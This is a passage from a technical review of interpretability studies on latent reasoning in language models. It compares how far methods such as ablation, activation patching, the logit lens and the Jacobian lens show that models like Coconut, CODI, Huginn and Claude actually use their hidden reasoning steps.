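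Coconut became less responsive to the edits during training. As the model moved through the stages with two and three latent tokens, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but the share of correct answers that followed the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The sharpest drop, about 31 percentage points, came in the first pass after a latent token replaced the third written step. Two more training runs showed similar drops of 45 and 39 points, and a Coconut model built on Llama-3.2-1B showed the same overall pattern. CODI, which has six latent tokens from the start, hardly followed the edits at any point, although Jin and colleagues had to adapt it to ProsQA.

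To check that the new latent token caused the drop, they kept one model at two latent tokens for six extra passes. The share stayed between 64% and 69%, then fell to 44% as soon as they added the third token. The drop was largest for three-step problems, whose entire solution had just become latent, while longer problems still had some written steps.

Jin and colleagues also replaced all the latent tokens with noise. Early in Coconut's training, this changed 13.9% of answers, and by the end it changed none. CODI's answers became insensitive to the noise sooner. By the end of training, noise also had little effect on the 41 problems where Coconut still followed the edit, so the model could apparently respond to the new fact without its latent tokens.

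For CODI on Llama, the result depended on what replaced the latent tokens. Zeros changed 36.9% of final answers, averages 0.4% and noise 1.4%. A researcher who tried only zeros might have concluded that the latent tokens held information the model needed.

### The same problems in two formats

The decline on ProsQA doesn't extend to all tasks. Jin and colleagues trained one Coconut model to answer GSM8K problems with a number and another to choose between two given answers. They tested near the start of latent training and at the end how often replacing all the latent tokens changed the answer.

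| | Two choices | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by noise, start to end | 31.6% to 10.1% | 64.1% to 87.4% |
| Answers changed by another question's tokens, start to end | 33.3% to 11.3% | 88.7% to 93.2% |
| Coconut's accuracy | 86.8% | 35.6% |
| Accuracy with written reasoning | 82.8% | 44.6% |

We should expect part of the rise in the open-ended column, because the number of latent tokens in these models grows from two at the start to six at the end, so the test replaces more of the reasoning. The fall in the two-choice column is more striking for the same reason.

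The levels in the two columns aren't directly comparable. A model that guesses at random after losing its latent tokens will keep its original answer about half the time when there are two options, but will rarely do so when the answer is a number. The two models were also trained separately from different starting points, so the format alone may not have caused the difference.

Coconut is more accurate than written reasoning in the format where its answers depend least on the latent tokens, and less accurate in the format where its answers depend on them most. High accuracy on a multiple-choice test is therefore poor evidence of latent reasoning. In the two-choice format, replacing the latent tokens with zeros corrected 18% of the model's wrong answers.

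### A partial repair

When Coconut replaces a written step, it also removes the training target for that step. Jin and colleagues restored a target by training each latent token, through the model's own output layer, to predict the category that the replaced step had reached. In the example about Tom, the latent token that replaces "every bompus is a wumpus" learns to predict the first token of "wumpus". The loss is

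L = −(1/N) [Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) + Σⱼ log p(cⱼ | hⱼ)]

The first sum covers the remaining text, as in ordinary Coconut. In the second, hⱼ is the j-th latent token and cⱼ is its target. N is the total number of targets.

They also tried replay, in which about 30% of the examples return to an earlier stage of training and keep at least one written step. They evaluated each model twice, once with all its reasoning latent and once with two latent tokens followed by written steps.

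| Training | Accuracy, all latent | Follows the edit, all latent | Accuracy, partly written | Follows the edit, partly written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.6% | 10.1% | 89.5% | 10.1% |
| Targets for latent tokens | 95.6% | 29.6% | 84.6% | 27.4% |
| Replay | 91.7% | 9.3% | 83.6% | 53.2% |
| Both | 95.8% | 28.2% | 88.0% | 55.5% |

The targets nearly triple the share of correct answers that follow the edit, without lowering accuracy when all the reasoning is latent. Replay helps only when the model writes some of its steps. No version matches the 72.5% of the model that writes all of its steps.

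Vocabulary projection would give a misleading picture of the repaired model. Training pushes the right category to the top of the list at each latent position, so the tokens should decode well. Yet about 70% of the model's correct answers still fail to follow the edit. The improvement also doesn't show that the model now relies more on its latent tokens, because editing the question doesn't test them directly.

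### Steering an answer through a latent token

Chang and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about Coconut and CODI models with up to 8 billion parameters. They slightly changed an early latent token and measured how often the answer changed. Rotating the token towards a latent token from a similar training problem changed 21.5% of answers. Moving it a small step in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer changed 24.1%. They take this as evidence that the latent tokens guide the reasoning.

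Removing all the latent tokens, however, changed only 10.7% of answers. Editing one token can have more effect than removing all of them because the edit adds new information. The second edit is calculated from the correct answer, so it can push the model towards that answer through a position that normally receives little attention. The experiment shows that latent tokens can influence the answer, but not that they usually determine it. Applying an edit of the same size to an ordinary token in the question would show whether this effect is specific to latent positions.

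Like the removal test, Chang and colleagues' transplants suggest that the answer depends little on the latent tokens. Inserting another problem's latent tokens changed 2.5% of answers, while inserting its written reasoning changed 95%. Chang and colleagues still describe the latent transplants as transferring a plan, because the small shifts in probability favoured the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. This is weak evidence for a transferred plan, since so few answers changed.

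These models also depend less on their latent tokens than the small models Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested on arithmetic. Size could be one reason, since larger models also changed fewer answers in the step-by-step study. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise found that the effect of exchanging latent tokens varies substantially between models, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

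### Backup routes

Aswal and colleagues point out that an unchanged answer after ablation doesn't prove that the latent tokens were unused. In the crossword problem, a model might normally take the 30 from a latent token and add it to 40. If a researcher removes that token, the question still includes the number of crosswords (3) and the time each one takes (10 minutes), so a model that can recompute 10 × 3 when it writes the answer will still reach 70.

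The backup can also be another latent token, as with the copies of the middle value that Liang and Pan found in CODI. The removal tests therefore show that a model can do without its latent tokens, but it may still use them when they are present.

Giving a model latent tokens that conflict with the question helps to separate the two, because a model that relies on its latent tokens should usually still follow them. Jin and colleagues tested this on ProsQA by swapping latent tokens between the original and edited versions of each question, which have different correct answers. Replacing all the latent tokens changed 2 of 2,430 answers. A backup route could explain this only if the model used it almost every time the latent tokens conflicted with the question.

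## Does a decodable pattern show which algorithm the model runs?

A decodable pattern doesn't by itself show which algorithm a model runs, because models without the proposed mechanism can produce the same pattern. Such patterns led to the claims that Coconut searches a graph breadth-first, keeping several paths open at once, and that CODI alternates between storing numbers and calculating with them. Control models reproduce much of both patterns. The best evidence for search comes from small models trained from scratch, where researchers also altered the latent tokens and checked how the answer changed.

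### Breadth-first search in Coconut

Breadth-first search explores a graph one level at a time. Suppose a puzzle states that Tom is a bompus and a lorpus, every bompus is a wumpus, every lorpus is a jompus and a yumpus, every wumpus is a zhorpus, and every jompus is a rempus. Starting from Tom, the search reaches these sets, called frontiers:

F₁ = {bompus, lorpus}

F₂ = {wumpus, jompus, yumpus}

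F₃ = {zhorpus, rempus}

If the question is whether Tom is a zhorpus or a gorpus, the search finds the answer at the third level. A model that writes out its steps has to choose between bompus and lorpus first, and lorpus doesn't lead to the answer. A latent token doesn't have to be a single word, so it could represent both, for example as the sum of their vectors, which researchers call superposition.

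*MUX* (2026) reports that Zhu and colleagues proved a two-layer transformer can search this way, working out whether one node in a graph is reachable from another by holding many frontiers in each latent token. It needs as many latent steps as the graph's diameter, the length of the longest of the shortest routes between connected nodes. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

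To look for signs of search in a trained Coconut model, Hao and colleagues ended its latent reasoning early and made it write the next step in words. They then calculated the probability of each category the model could name, multiplying the probabilities of the tokens because a name usually takes several. For example, if "bompus" consisted of three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 1, its probability would be 0.54.

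In the main example, Alex belongs to four categories at the first level. After one latent token, "lempus" had the highest probability, 0.33. After two, "rorpus" had the highest, 0.87. "Rorpus" lies below "grimpus", not "lempus", so a greedy search would have stayed with "lempus" and not reached it. Across the test set, the probability was typically spread over several candidates after the first latent token and more concentrated after the second.

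However, a language model that is unsure what to write next also spreads its probability over several words. To count as search, the computation would have to follow the links from each candidate and use the results. Hao and colleagues' accuracy figures also give some reason to doubt that Coconut searches. When they replaced the latent tokens with learned placeholders but kept the gradual training, the model scored 96.6% on ProsQA, compared with 97.0% for Coconut. The gap was larger on arithmetic, where the model with placeholders scored 24.1% and Coconut scored 34.1%.

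### The same pattern in control models

Aswal and colleagues checked whether the placeholder model also shows the search pattern. This model uses the same placeholder vectors for every problem and doesn't feed hidden states back in as input. It can still compute at the placeholder positions, because they can attend to the question. A second control keeps Coconut's feedback but disrupts its training schedule by drawing 30% of training steps from other stages.

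The table shows how often the highest-ranked candidate at each level led to the right answer on ProsQA. All the models are built on GPT-2.

| Latent tokens or placeholders | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 65.1% | 63.2% | 85.2% | 92.9% |
| Placeholders | 64.9% | 71.6% | 88.6% | 97.3% |
| Coconut, mixed schedule | 90.7% | 89.1% | 86.6% | 70.9% |
| CODI | 64.4% | 51.0% | 66.7% | 78.6% |

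The placeholder model closely matches Coconut. Its uncertainty also falls similarly, from 0.51 to 0.13 compared with 0.47 to 0.14 for Coconut, on a scale from 0 (all the probability on one candidate) to 1 (an even spread). The mixed schedule reverses the trend in accuracy even though the feedback is intact. On Llama-3.2-1B, the placeholder model again reproduces Coconut's pattern, but the mixed schedule does not reverse the accuracy trend.

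These results show that the pattern isn't evidence for a search that depends on feeding latent tokens back in. They don't rule out that Coconut is searching, since the placeholder model might carry out a search across its layers.

After one latent token, the total probability that Aswal and colleagues' Coconut model gives to all the candidates rounds to zero, so the apparent competition is between words the model would almost never write at that point. Hao and colleagues' example doesn't have this problem, since "lempus" alone had a probability of 0.33.

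### Where superposition appears

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for superposition in three settings. The first was Soft Thinking, a method that needs no training. Instead of choosing one token, it feeds back an average of token embeddings weighted by their probabilities:

ẽ = Σₖ pₖ eₖ

If the model gives "add" a probability of 0.7 and "subtract" 0.3, the next input is 70% of the embedding for "add" plus 30% of the embedding for "subtract". In practice, the mixtures were almost entirely one token. For QwQ-32B, a model trained for written reasoning, their average entropy was 0.18 nats, about the same as a 96-to-4 split between two tokens. Replacing a mixture with its top token hardly changed the hidden states, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between the original and new states. Many mixtures combined punctuation marks or prepositions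 rather than different ways to solve the problem.

To test stronger mixtures, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Qwen2-1.5B equal blends of random tokens. The entropy measured with the logit lens still collapsed in the last layers, while it stayed high in a copy of the model with random weights. They attribute the difference to pretraining, which rewards committing to a next token. But a network with random weights has no learned preference for any token, so its high entropy doesn't show that it preserves the mixture. The pretrained model could also keep information about the mixture in a form the logit lens can't detect.

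The second setting was Coconut fine-tuned from GPT-2. It scored 99.0% on ProsQA with latent tokens and 96.6% without them. When the researchers projected the latent tokens onto the vocabulary and compared the categories in the puzzle, the final answer ranked highest from the start. In a model that writes out its steps, the next category on the path ranked highest at first, and the final answer did so only at the end. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that Coconut finds the answer while reading the question and then copies it through the latent tokens.

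This looks very different from Hao and colleagues' search tree, although both come from Coconut on the same task. Hao and colleagues measured what the model would write if forced to continue the proof, which requires a next step even if the model already has the answer. Projection measures which category the latent token itself favours. The algorithm the model appears to run can therefore depend on the choice of readout.

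Superposition appeared only in the third setting, a small transformer trained from scratch on simplified ProsQA puzzles. In the two-layer version, the correct next category had the highest probability at intermediate steps, but its neighbours still had substantial probability. This model also needed its latent tokens, while deeper ones relied on them less.

| Number of layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
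| Accuracy with latent tokens | 94.5% | 96.2% | 80.7% | 61.6% |
| Accuracy without latent tokens | 13.8% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 63.0% |

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that models with more capacity learn shortcuts instead. However, their training teaches the model to predict the i-th node on the path after i latent tokens. A model that can't yet identify the right branch would divide its probability among the neighbours, so the training encourages this pattern. A two-layer model that first learned to write the steps behaved similarly, so pretraining on written steps isn't enough to prevent the pattern.

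### Storing and calculating in CODI

The second claim comes from *Scratchpad Thinking*, which argues that when CODI does arithmetic, it stores numbers at even-numbered latent steps and calculates with them at odd-numbered ones. This would explain Shen and colleagues' example about teachers, in which 69 alternates with a hyphen.

Aswal and colleagues counted how often each latent position decodes to an intermediate result from the reference solution. They also tested a GPT-2 model that had been trained only to write out its reasoning, and forced it to take latent steps.

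| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 75.1% | 0.5% | 73.0% | 0.4% | 70.8% | 0.5% | 70.1% |
| Coconut | 29.4% | 73.0% | 19.7% | 71.6% | 30.4% | 64.8% | 29.2% |
| Written reasoning | 51.6% | 7.1% | 40.6% | 10.3% | 39.4% | 12.1% | 36.2% |
| Placeholders | 65.4% | 65.6% | 64.3% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 58.9% | 58.6% |

CODI alternates most sharply, but the model that never trained on latent tokens alternates too, so learning to write equations might be enough to produce the alternation. The placeholder model doesn't alternate. It shows intermediate results more often overall than CODI (62.1% against 41.5%), but its accuracy is much lower (26.4% against 41.8%).

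The order of the results also fits the claim poorly. CODI's first latent position contains the first intermediate result in 63.9% of problems, but its third position contains the third result in only 15.3%. The model often repeats an earlier result instead of moving on to the next one.

These controls weaken the argument from decoding, but *Scratchpad Thinking* also reports interventions. Disrupting numerical features did the most damage at even steps, and when the researchers forced CODI to answer early, accuracy jumped after odd steps. The second result suggests that a latent token can contribute to the answer even when it is unreadable.

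The earlier patching experiments on the recruitment problem also support the idea that latent vectors store intermediate values. A further test in that study removed the numbers from the model's representation of the question by averaging the representation over many versions of the question. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring its latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% when the question was intact. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, but vectors with different values didn't help. The vectors therefore seem to contribute mainly the intermediate values, which can't replace the question.

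Intermediate values appear at different positions in different studies, so storage may not alternate with calculation in every CODI model. The recruitment study found its two intermediate values at the third and fifth vectors. Aswal and colleagues trained their own CODI on the same base model, Llama-3.2-1B, and found intermediate results mainly at the first, fourth and seventh positions. In Liang and Pan's three-layer model, every latent position contained the middle value of a two-step problem.

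### How much influence do the latent tokens have?

Aswal and colleagues also removed the latent tokens or placeholders from their GPT-2 models.

| Accuracy | ProsQA | ProsQA, removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Placeholders | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, mixed schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

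As in the early-stopping tests, Coconut and CODI need their latent tokens for arithmetic but not for ProsQA. The last row is the most surprising because the mixed-schedule model's latent tokens contain intermediate results at 42% of positions, yet removing the tokens makes its arithmetic more accurate. Someone who saw only the decoded numbers would probably have concluded that the tokens helped.

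To measure how far a state can determine the answer, Aswal and colleagues used a form of activation patching. Suppose the answer to one problem is 70 and the answer to another is 21. They run the second problem but copy in a hidden state, or a group of them, from the first. They then compare the model's predictions with those from the first problem:

IE = 1 − D(patched) / D(unpatched)

IE is the indirect effect, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first problem's predictions over the answer tokens. The indirect effect is 1 if patching fully restores those predictions, 0 if it changes nothing, and negative if it makes the match worse.

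On arithmetic, copying all of Coconut's latent tokens reduced the average divergence from 10.16 to 3.17, an indirect effect of about 0.69. Copying the states at the question's positions had an effect of 0.52. For CODI, the question had the larger effect, at about 0.60 compared with 0.48 for the latent tokens. On ProsQA, the effect for Coconut was 0.07 for the latent tokens and 0.90 for the question, so the question almost entirely determined the answer.

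The next experiment located the influence within each latent token. For every problem, a gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the latent token would most affect the loss on the correct answer. Aswal and colleagues found the smallest set of directions that accounted for 95% of these gradients, measured by their squared size. With those directions as the columns of a matrix B, they changed the token h to

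h′ = h + (α − 1)BBᵀh

An α of 0 removes the part of the token that lies along those directions, and an α above 1 amplifies it.

In Coconut's arithmetic model, the set contained an average of 127 directions out of 768. Removing them cut accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, nearly as low as without any latent tokens. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at 34.6%. The removed part had about 37% of the token vector's length, slightly less than expected for random directions, so the difference isn't due to the size of the change. In CODI, the set was smaller (36 directions on average), and removing it lowered accuracy from 41.8% to 35.7%.

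On ProsQA, removing the corresponding directions had no effect on Coconut. Amplifying them a hundredfold changed 34.4% of its answers, compared with 1.2% for random directions. Aswal and colleagues take this as evidence that latent tokens influence a model to varying degrees, rather than being simply used or bypassed. The differences between tasks and models support that view well. The amplification result is weaker evidence, because latent tokens never reach such values in normal use and amplifying the directions tenfold changed only 0.2% of answers.

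The number of sensitive directions gives some support for alternation in CODI. At its first six latent positions on arithmetic, the counts are 51, 14, 64, 18, 57 and 13, with the larger counts at the positions where intermediate results are readable. None of the other GPT-2 models, including the one with placeholders, alternates as regularly. The readable and unreadable positions in this CODI model therefore seem to affect the answer in different ways, though the counts don't show what the unreadable ones compute. The same measurement on Llama shows no clear alternation.

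### Movement from one latent token to the next

Another approach ignores what the latent tokens decode to and studies how they change. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, treated the six latent tokens z₁ to z₆ as points along a path. To measure stability, they compared the lengths of consecutive steps:

λ(t) = log( ‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖ / ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖ )

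λ is negative when the movement shrinks from one step to the next, for example from length 10 to length 5. On GSM8K problems with GPT-2, λ stayed negative for CODI, and the paper describes CODI as a stable attractor. For Coconut, λ spiked sharply above zero in the middle of the sequence, and the paper describes Coconut as an unstable, expanding system that explores several candidate paths.

A longer step is weak evidence of exploration. A Lyapunov exponent normally measures whether two paths that start close together move apart, but this formula uses only one path. Coconut also replaces each equation with two latent tokens, so a jump in the middle could mark the start of a new equation. The study has no placeholder control, and Duraipandian and colleagues acknowledge that linking these movements to reasoning would require causal tests.

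Another of their measurements fits the alternation in CODI better. CODI's consecutive steps tend to point in opposite directions, as they would if the model moved back and forth between two kinds of state.

How much latent tokens change from one step to the next is also an unreliable guide to how much they influence the answer. In Aswal and colleagues' GPT-2 models, Coconut's latent tokens barely changed on ProsQA, where they had little influence, and changed more on arithmetic. But on Llama they barely changed on arithmetic, yet removing them lowered accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%.

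### A pattern, a control and an intervention

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, provide the strongest evidence of search so far. They trained four-layer models from scratch on puzzles like those in ProsQA, with answers three to six links away, and tested them on answers up to 12 links away. The latent reasoning models learned only from questions and answers. On the longer puzzles, they were more accurate than models that answered immediately, used placeholders or wrote out their steps.

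The study also suggests how models solve such puzzles without search. ProsQA's graph generator tends to give the correct option fewer incoming links than the wrong one. When Cheng and Zhang reversed this difference without changing the right answer, accuracy fell substantially in the immediate-answer and placeholder models, but much less in the latent reasoning models.

They then tested whether puzzles with similar breadth-first search frontiers at a given level also had similar latent tokens. This held in the latent reasoning models, and later tokens matched deeper levels. The pattern was clearest in a version that had to write its answer from the latent tokens alone, without access to the question. The placeholder model showed almost no such progression.

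For the intervention, Cheng and Zhang edited one link on the path to the correct answer and one on a separate path, so that the two paths swapped endpoints. They then copied a single latent token from the run on the edited puzzle into the original run and let the model recompute the later tokens. If the model searches outward from the start, a change near the start should affect early latent tokens, and a distant change should affect only later ones. The model that answered from latent tokens alone showed this pattern. The pattern was less clear in the version that could still see the question, which is closer to Coconut, and absent in the placeholder model.

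Cheng and Zhang also found much of the mechanism. They reduced the recurrent part of the model from 20 components to eight, and the reduced model still made the same choice as the full model on 90.9% of longer puzzles. One of the eight, an attention head, looks up a statement by its first category and retrieves its second, the operation needed to move one link further.

Together, the three kinds of evidence support the conclusion that this small model's latent tokens carry information about progressively more distant links, and that its answer depends on that information. The control makes it unlikely that extra positions alone would produce the same behaviour. But the model doesn't follow the textbook algorithm exactly, since it handles paths of 12 links with six latent tokens, and its accuracy hardly changes with five or seven tokens.

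The intervention also does not show whether the model holds several paths at once. A model that followed only the correct path, one link at a time, would respond to these edits in the same way. The similarity to whole frontiers suggests that the model also keeps other branches, but that evidence is correlational.

A more direct test would use two versions of Tom's puzzle. In the original, the path to zhorpus runs through bompus, and in the edited version it would run through lorpus. The first frontier would be the same in both. We could then copy the first latent token from the original into the edited version. The model should still be able to reach zhorpus if that token holds both branches, but should fail if it holds only bompus and the model can't recover the lorpus branch from the question.

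## What can be decoded when the hidden steps are layers or loops?

Researchers can decode intermediate results from layers and loops, and in several cases they have shown that the model uses them. Decoding is often harder here than with latent tokens because layers and loops don't have their own positions in the sequence. In an ordinary model, researchers have to find where in the stack of layers an intermediate result appears. In a recurrent-depth model, the same layers run several times, and a readout that works after one layer can return nonsense after the next.

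### Two steps in one forward pass

Suppose a model has to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" without writing anything first. Earlier layers could identify the state as Texas, and later layers could then find its capital. But the layers run in a fixed order, so if Texas is identified only after the layers that store state capitals, the model can't go back to them in the same pass.

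In 2024, researchers were still asking whether models reason in hidden steps at all, as in Yang and colleagues' *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* Biran and colleagues explored the limits of such reasoning in *Hopping Too Late*. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) cites *Hopping Too Late* among studies in which ordinary transformers spread a step-by-step search across their layers and struggle to learn it.

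In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the Dallas question. They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model's internal features contribute to one another and to the output on a single prompt. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can associate with a concept, such as Texas. To make the graph, they replaced parts of the model with more interpretable components trained to approximate those parts, as the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

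Because the graph describes an approximation of the model, it is only a hypothesis about how the real model works. The researchers tested the two-step account by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". The two-step account predicts this answer, but the California features might also promote "Sacramento" directly, without a separate step that looks up a capital. Later experiments with another method addressed this possibility.

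### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, for reading middle layers. It measures how a small change to a hidden state would affect what the model writes, now or later.

For one prompt, the Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in each number of a final-layer state for a tiny change in each number of an earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues calculate it for the final-layer states at the same position and every later one. They then average over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer:

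Jₗ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

To read a hidden state from layer l, they multiply it by this matrix and pass the result through the normal output layer:

softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which Jₗ leaves the state unchanged. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, but only the J-lens gives interpretable readings at earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate steps.

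Including later positions matters because a model often retrieves facts before it uses them. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model may retrieve "basketball" at "Jordan", even though that is very unlikely to be the next word. The logit lens detects words the model is about to predict, while the J-lens also detects words that the state makes more likely later. According to the review, versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests.

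The J-lens recovered both intermediate results when Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps. At the final position of the prompt, 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the layers, followed by 42 about eight percentage points later. The answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the same depths mattered for the calculation. The review calls this result particularly convincing, partly because the numbers appeared in the same order when their directions were instead derived from differences between average activations.

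### Swapping the middle step

The J-lens also gives each vocabulary token a direction vₜ at each layer, which researchers can use to edit a state. To replace "spider" with "ant", Gurnee and colleagues put the two directions side by side in a matrix V. They calculate how much of each the state contains, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. They then exchange the two amounts:

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

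Swapping part of the model's state while keeping the rest the same changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6 on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps made the predicted new answer rank first in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

This raises the same doubt as the California experiment, since the "ant" direction might already contain some of the answer "6". To check, the researchers swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer itself at different depths. If the intermediate swap worked only because it carried some of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the layers. The review agrees that this counts against that explanation, but its own replication on Qwen 3.6 27B found some prompts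 where the two swaps were about equally effective.

Gurnee and colleagues call the part of a model's representation that the J-lens can capture the J-space. It consists of combinations of J-lens directions, typically no more than 25 at a time, with non-negative weights. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states.

This small part still strongly affects two-step answers. The researchers built a direction for each intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging states from prompts that implied the concept. They split each direction into a J-space part, which typically held 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, or on 6% when they held the concept's J-space values fixed.

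### Readable in every task, used in some

Another experiment tested whether the model uses what the J-lens decodes. The model read a Spanish passage that never named the language, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its hidden states. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in both tasks, so its presence didn't show whether the answer depended on it.

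When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at roughly the right place, but the J-lens showed no numbers for the line length. When the model was asked how many characters the line had, the numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer. The model therefore has access to the length in both cases, but the lens shows it only when the model has to report it or reason with it.

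Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Removing them across the widest range cut accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This suggests that written steps can partly replace the J-space's role in silent reasoning.

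The paper's title refers to a theory of consciousness, and the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses that comparison.

### What the J-lens misses

The J-lens outputs only single tokens, a limit that Concept Lens tries to overcome. The J-lens also gives an unstructured list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear without any indication of how they relate. In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, most readings are uninterpretable, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack interpretable concepts or the lens fails to read them.

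*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that averaging favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across contexts and positions. Such a direction can account for almost any share of the variance, so a high-ranking word may make up little of the state. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a small share of position pairs dominates the Jacobians and proposes leaving out the rest as noise.

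Some intermediate concepts may not be in verbal form. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) tested five models that handle both text and images on questions such as which continent the biggest land animal lives on, where the unstated concept is an elephant. A method that turns hidden states into pictures recovered the concept at the end of the phrase describing it in at least two-thirds of the questions each model answered correctly. The logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens ranked the concept among the top ten words in at most four questions per model.

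The review recommends the J-lens more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them, and says to expect false positives. In a comment on the review, a reader reported a small test that used the lens to detect when a version of Qwen2.5-7B had silently followed a hint. The lens produced no clear false signal on control inputs. It scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a simple classifier based on word frequencies, but this lead was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

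### How Huginn repeats its layers

Huginn is a recurrent-depth language model with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers, or blocks. Two form the prelude, which processes the input once. Four more, R1 to R4, form the loop, and the last two form the coda, which prepares the output. If e is the prelude's output and s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the state after loop k, then

s⁽ᵏ⁾ = R4(R3(R2(R1(e, s⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾))))

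The first state, s⁽⁰⁾, is random noise. The model receives e again at the start of every loop, so the state doesn't have to store the question. With 16 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 blocks.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for intermediate results in Huginn while it solved small arithmetic problems without writing any steps. They read the state after every block with the logit lens and with what they call the coda lens, which first passes the state through the model's coda.

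The readings depended heavily on the combination of block and lens. These are the top five tokens in one of their examples:

| Block | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The two readings in each row come from the same hidden state. Someone using only the logit lens would conclude that R4 contains nothing about arithmetic, but the coda lens gives only digits. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 differs from the other blocks because its output must work as input to both the next loop and the coda.

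*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports a different pattern on chat prompts, where the logit lens gave the model's actual next token slightly more probability after R4, the last block of each loop, than after the other blocks. Wang and Reid averaged over all positions, while Lu and colleagues read the last position of arithmetic questions, so R4 may be unreadable only in some settings.

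### Following two numbers through the loops

Lu and colleagues then tracked how the ranks of intermediate and final results changed from loop to loop. If Huginn worked through 2 × 3 + 1 in order, the intermediate result, 6, should rise in rank before the answer, 7. They used 67 problems that the model had answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. To avoid the jumps between blocks, they read only R3 with the logit lens and only R4 with the coda lens.

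Both numbers rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final answer generally ranked above the intermediate result. In most examples this order reversed around the sixth loop, and Lu and colleagues leave the explanation to later work. They find little evidence of a step-by-step chain but don't rule one out. A chain could run within the first loop or two, where an average over whole loops would hide the order of its steps.

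Huginn's accuracy also gives little reason to expect that it performs long hidden calculations. It answered only 19% of the small arithmetic problems correctly. On GSM8K, increasing the number of loops from 4 to 32 raised accuracy from 3.1% to 4.9%, and 256 loops brought no further gain. With written reasoning, accuracy was 24.9% under strict scoring and 38.1% under lenient scoring.

### Why a lens can fail one block later

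Each block can change what a given direction means, and the coda learned to process only the output of R4. The J-lens uses an average Jacobian to correct for these changes, which works only if changing a state in the same way has similar effects across prompts. For example, if a small change to a state raises one number in the final state by 2 on one prompt and lowers it by 2 on another, the average effect is zero even though both effects are real.

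Wang and Reid measured how far this average remains useful in two looped models. In Huginn, a lens worked only on states from within about two loops before the point it was fitted for, so they fitted separate lenses for different loops. On a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" ranked first at loops 2 to 3 with the lens for loop 4, at loop 7 with the lens for loop 8, and at loops 14 to 15 with the lens for the final output. A researcher using only the final-output lens would have concluded that the answer appeared near the end.

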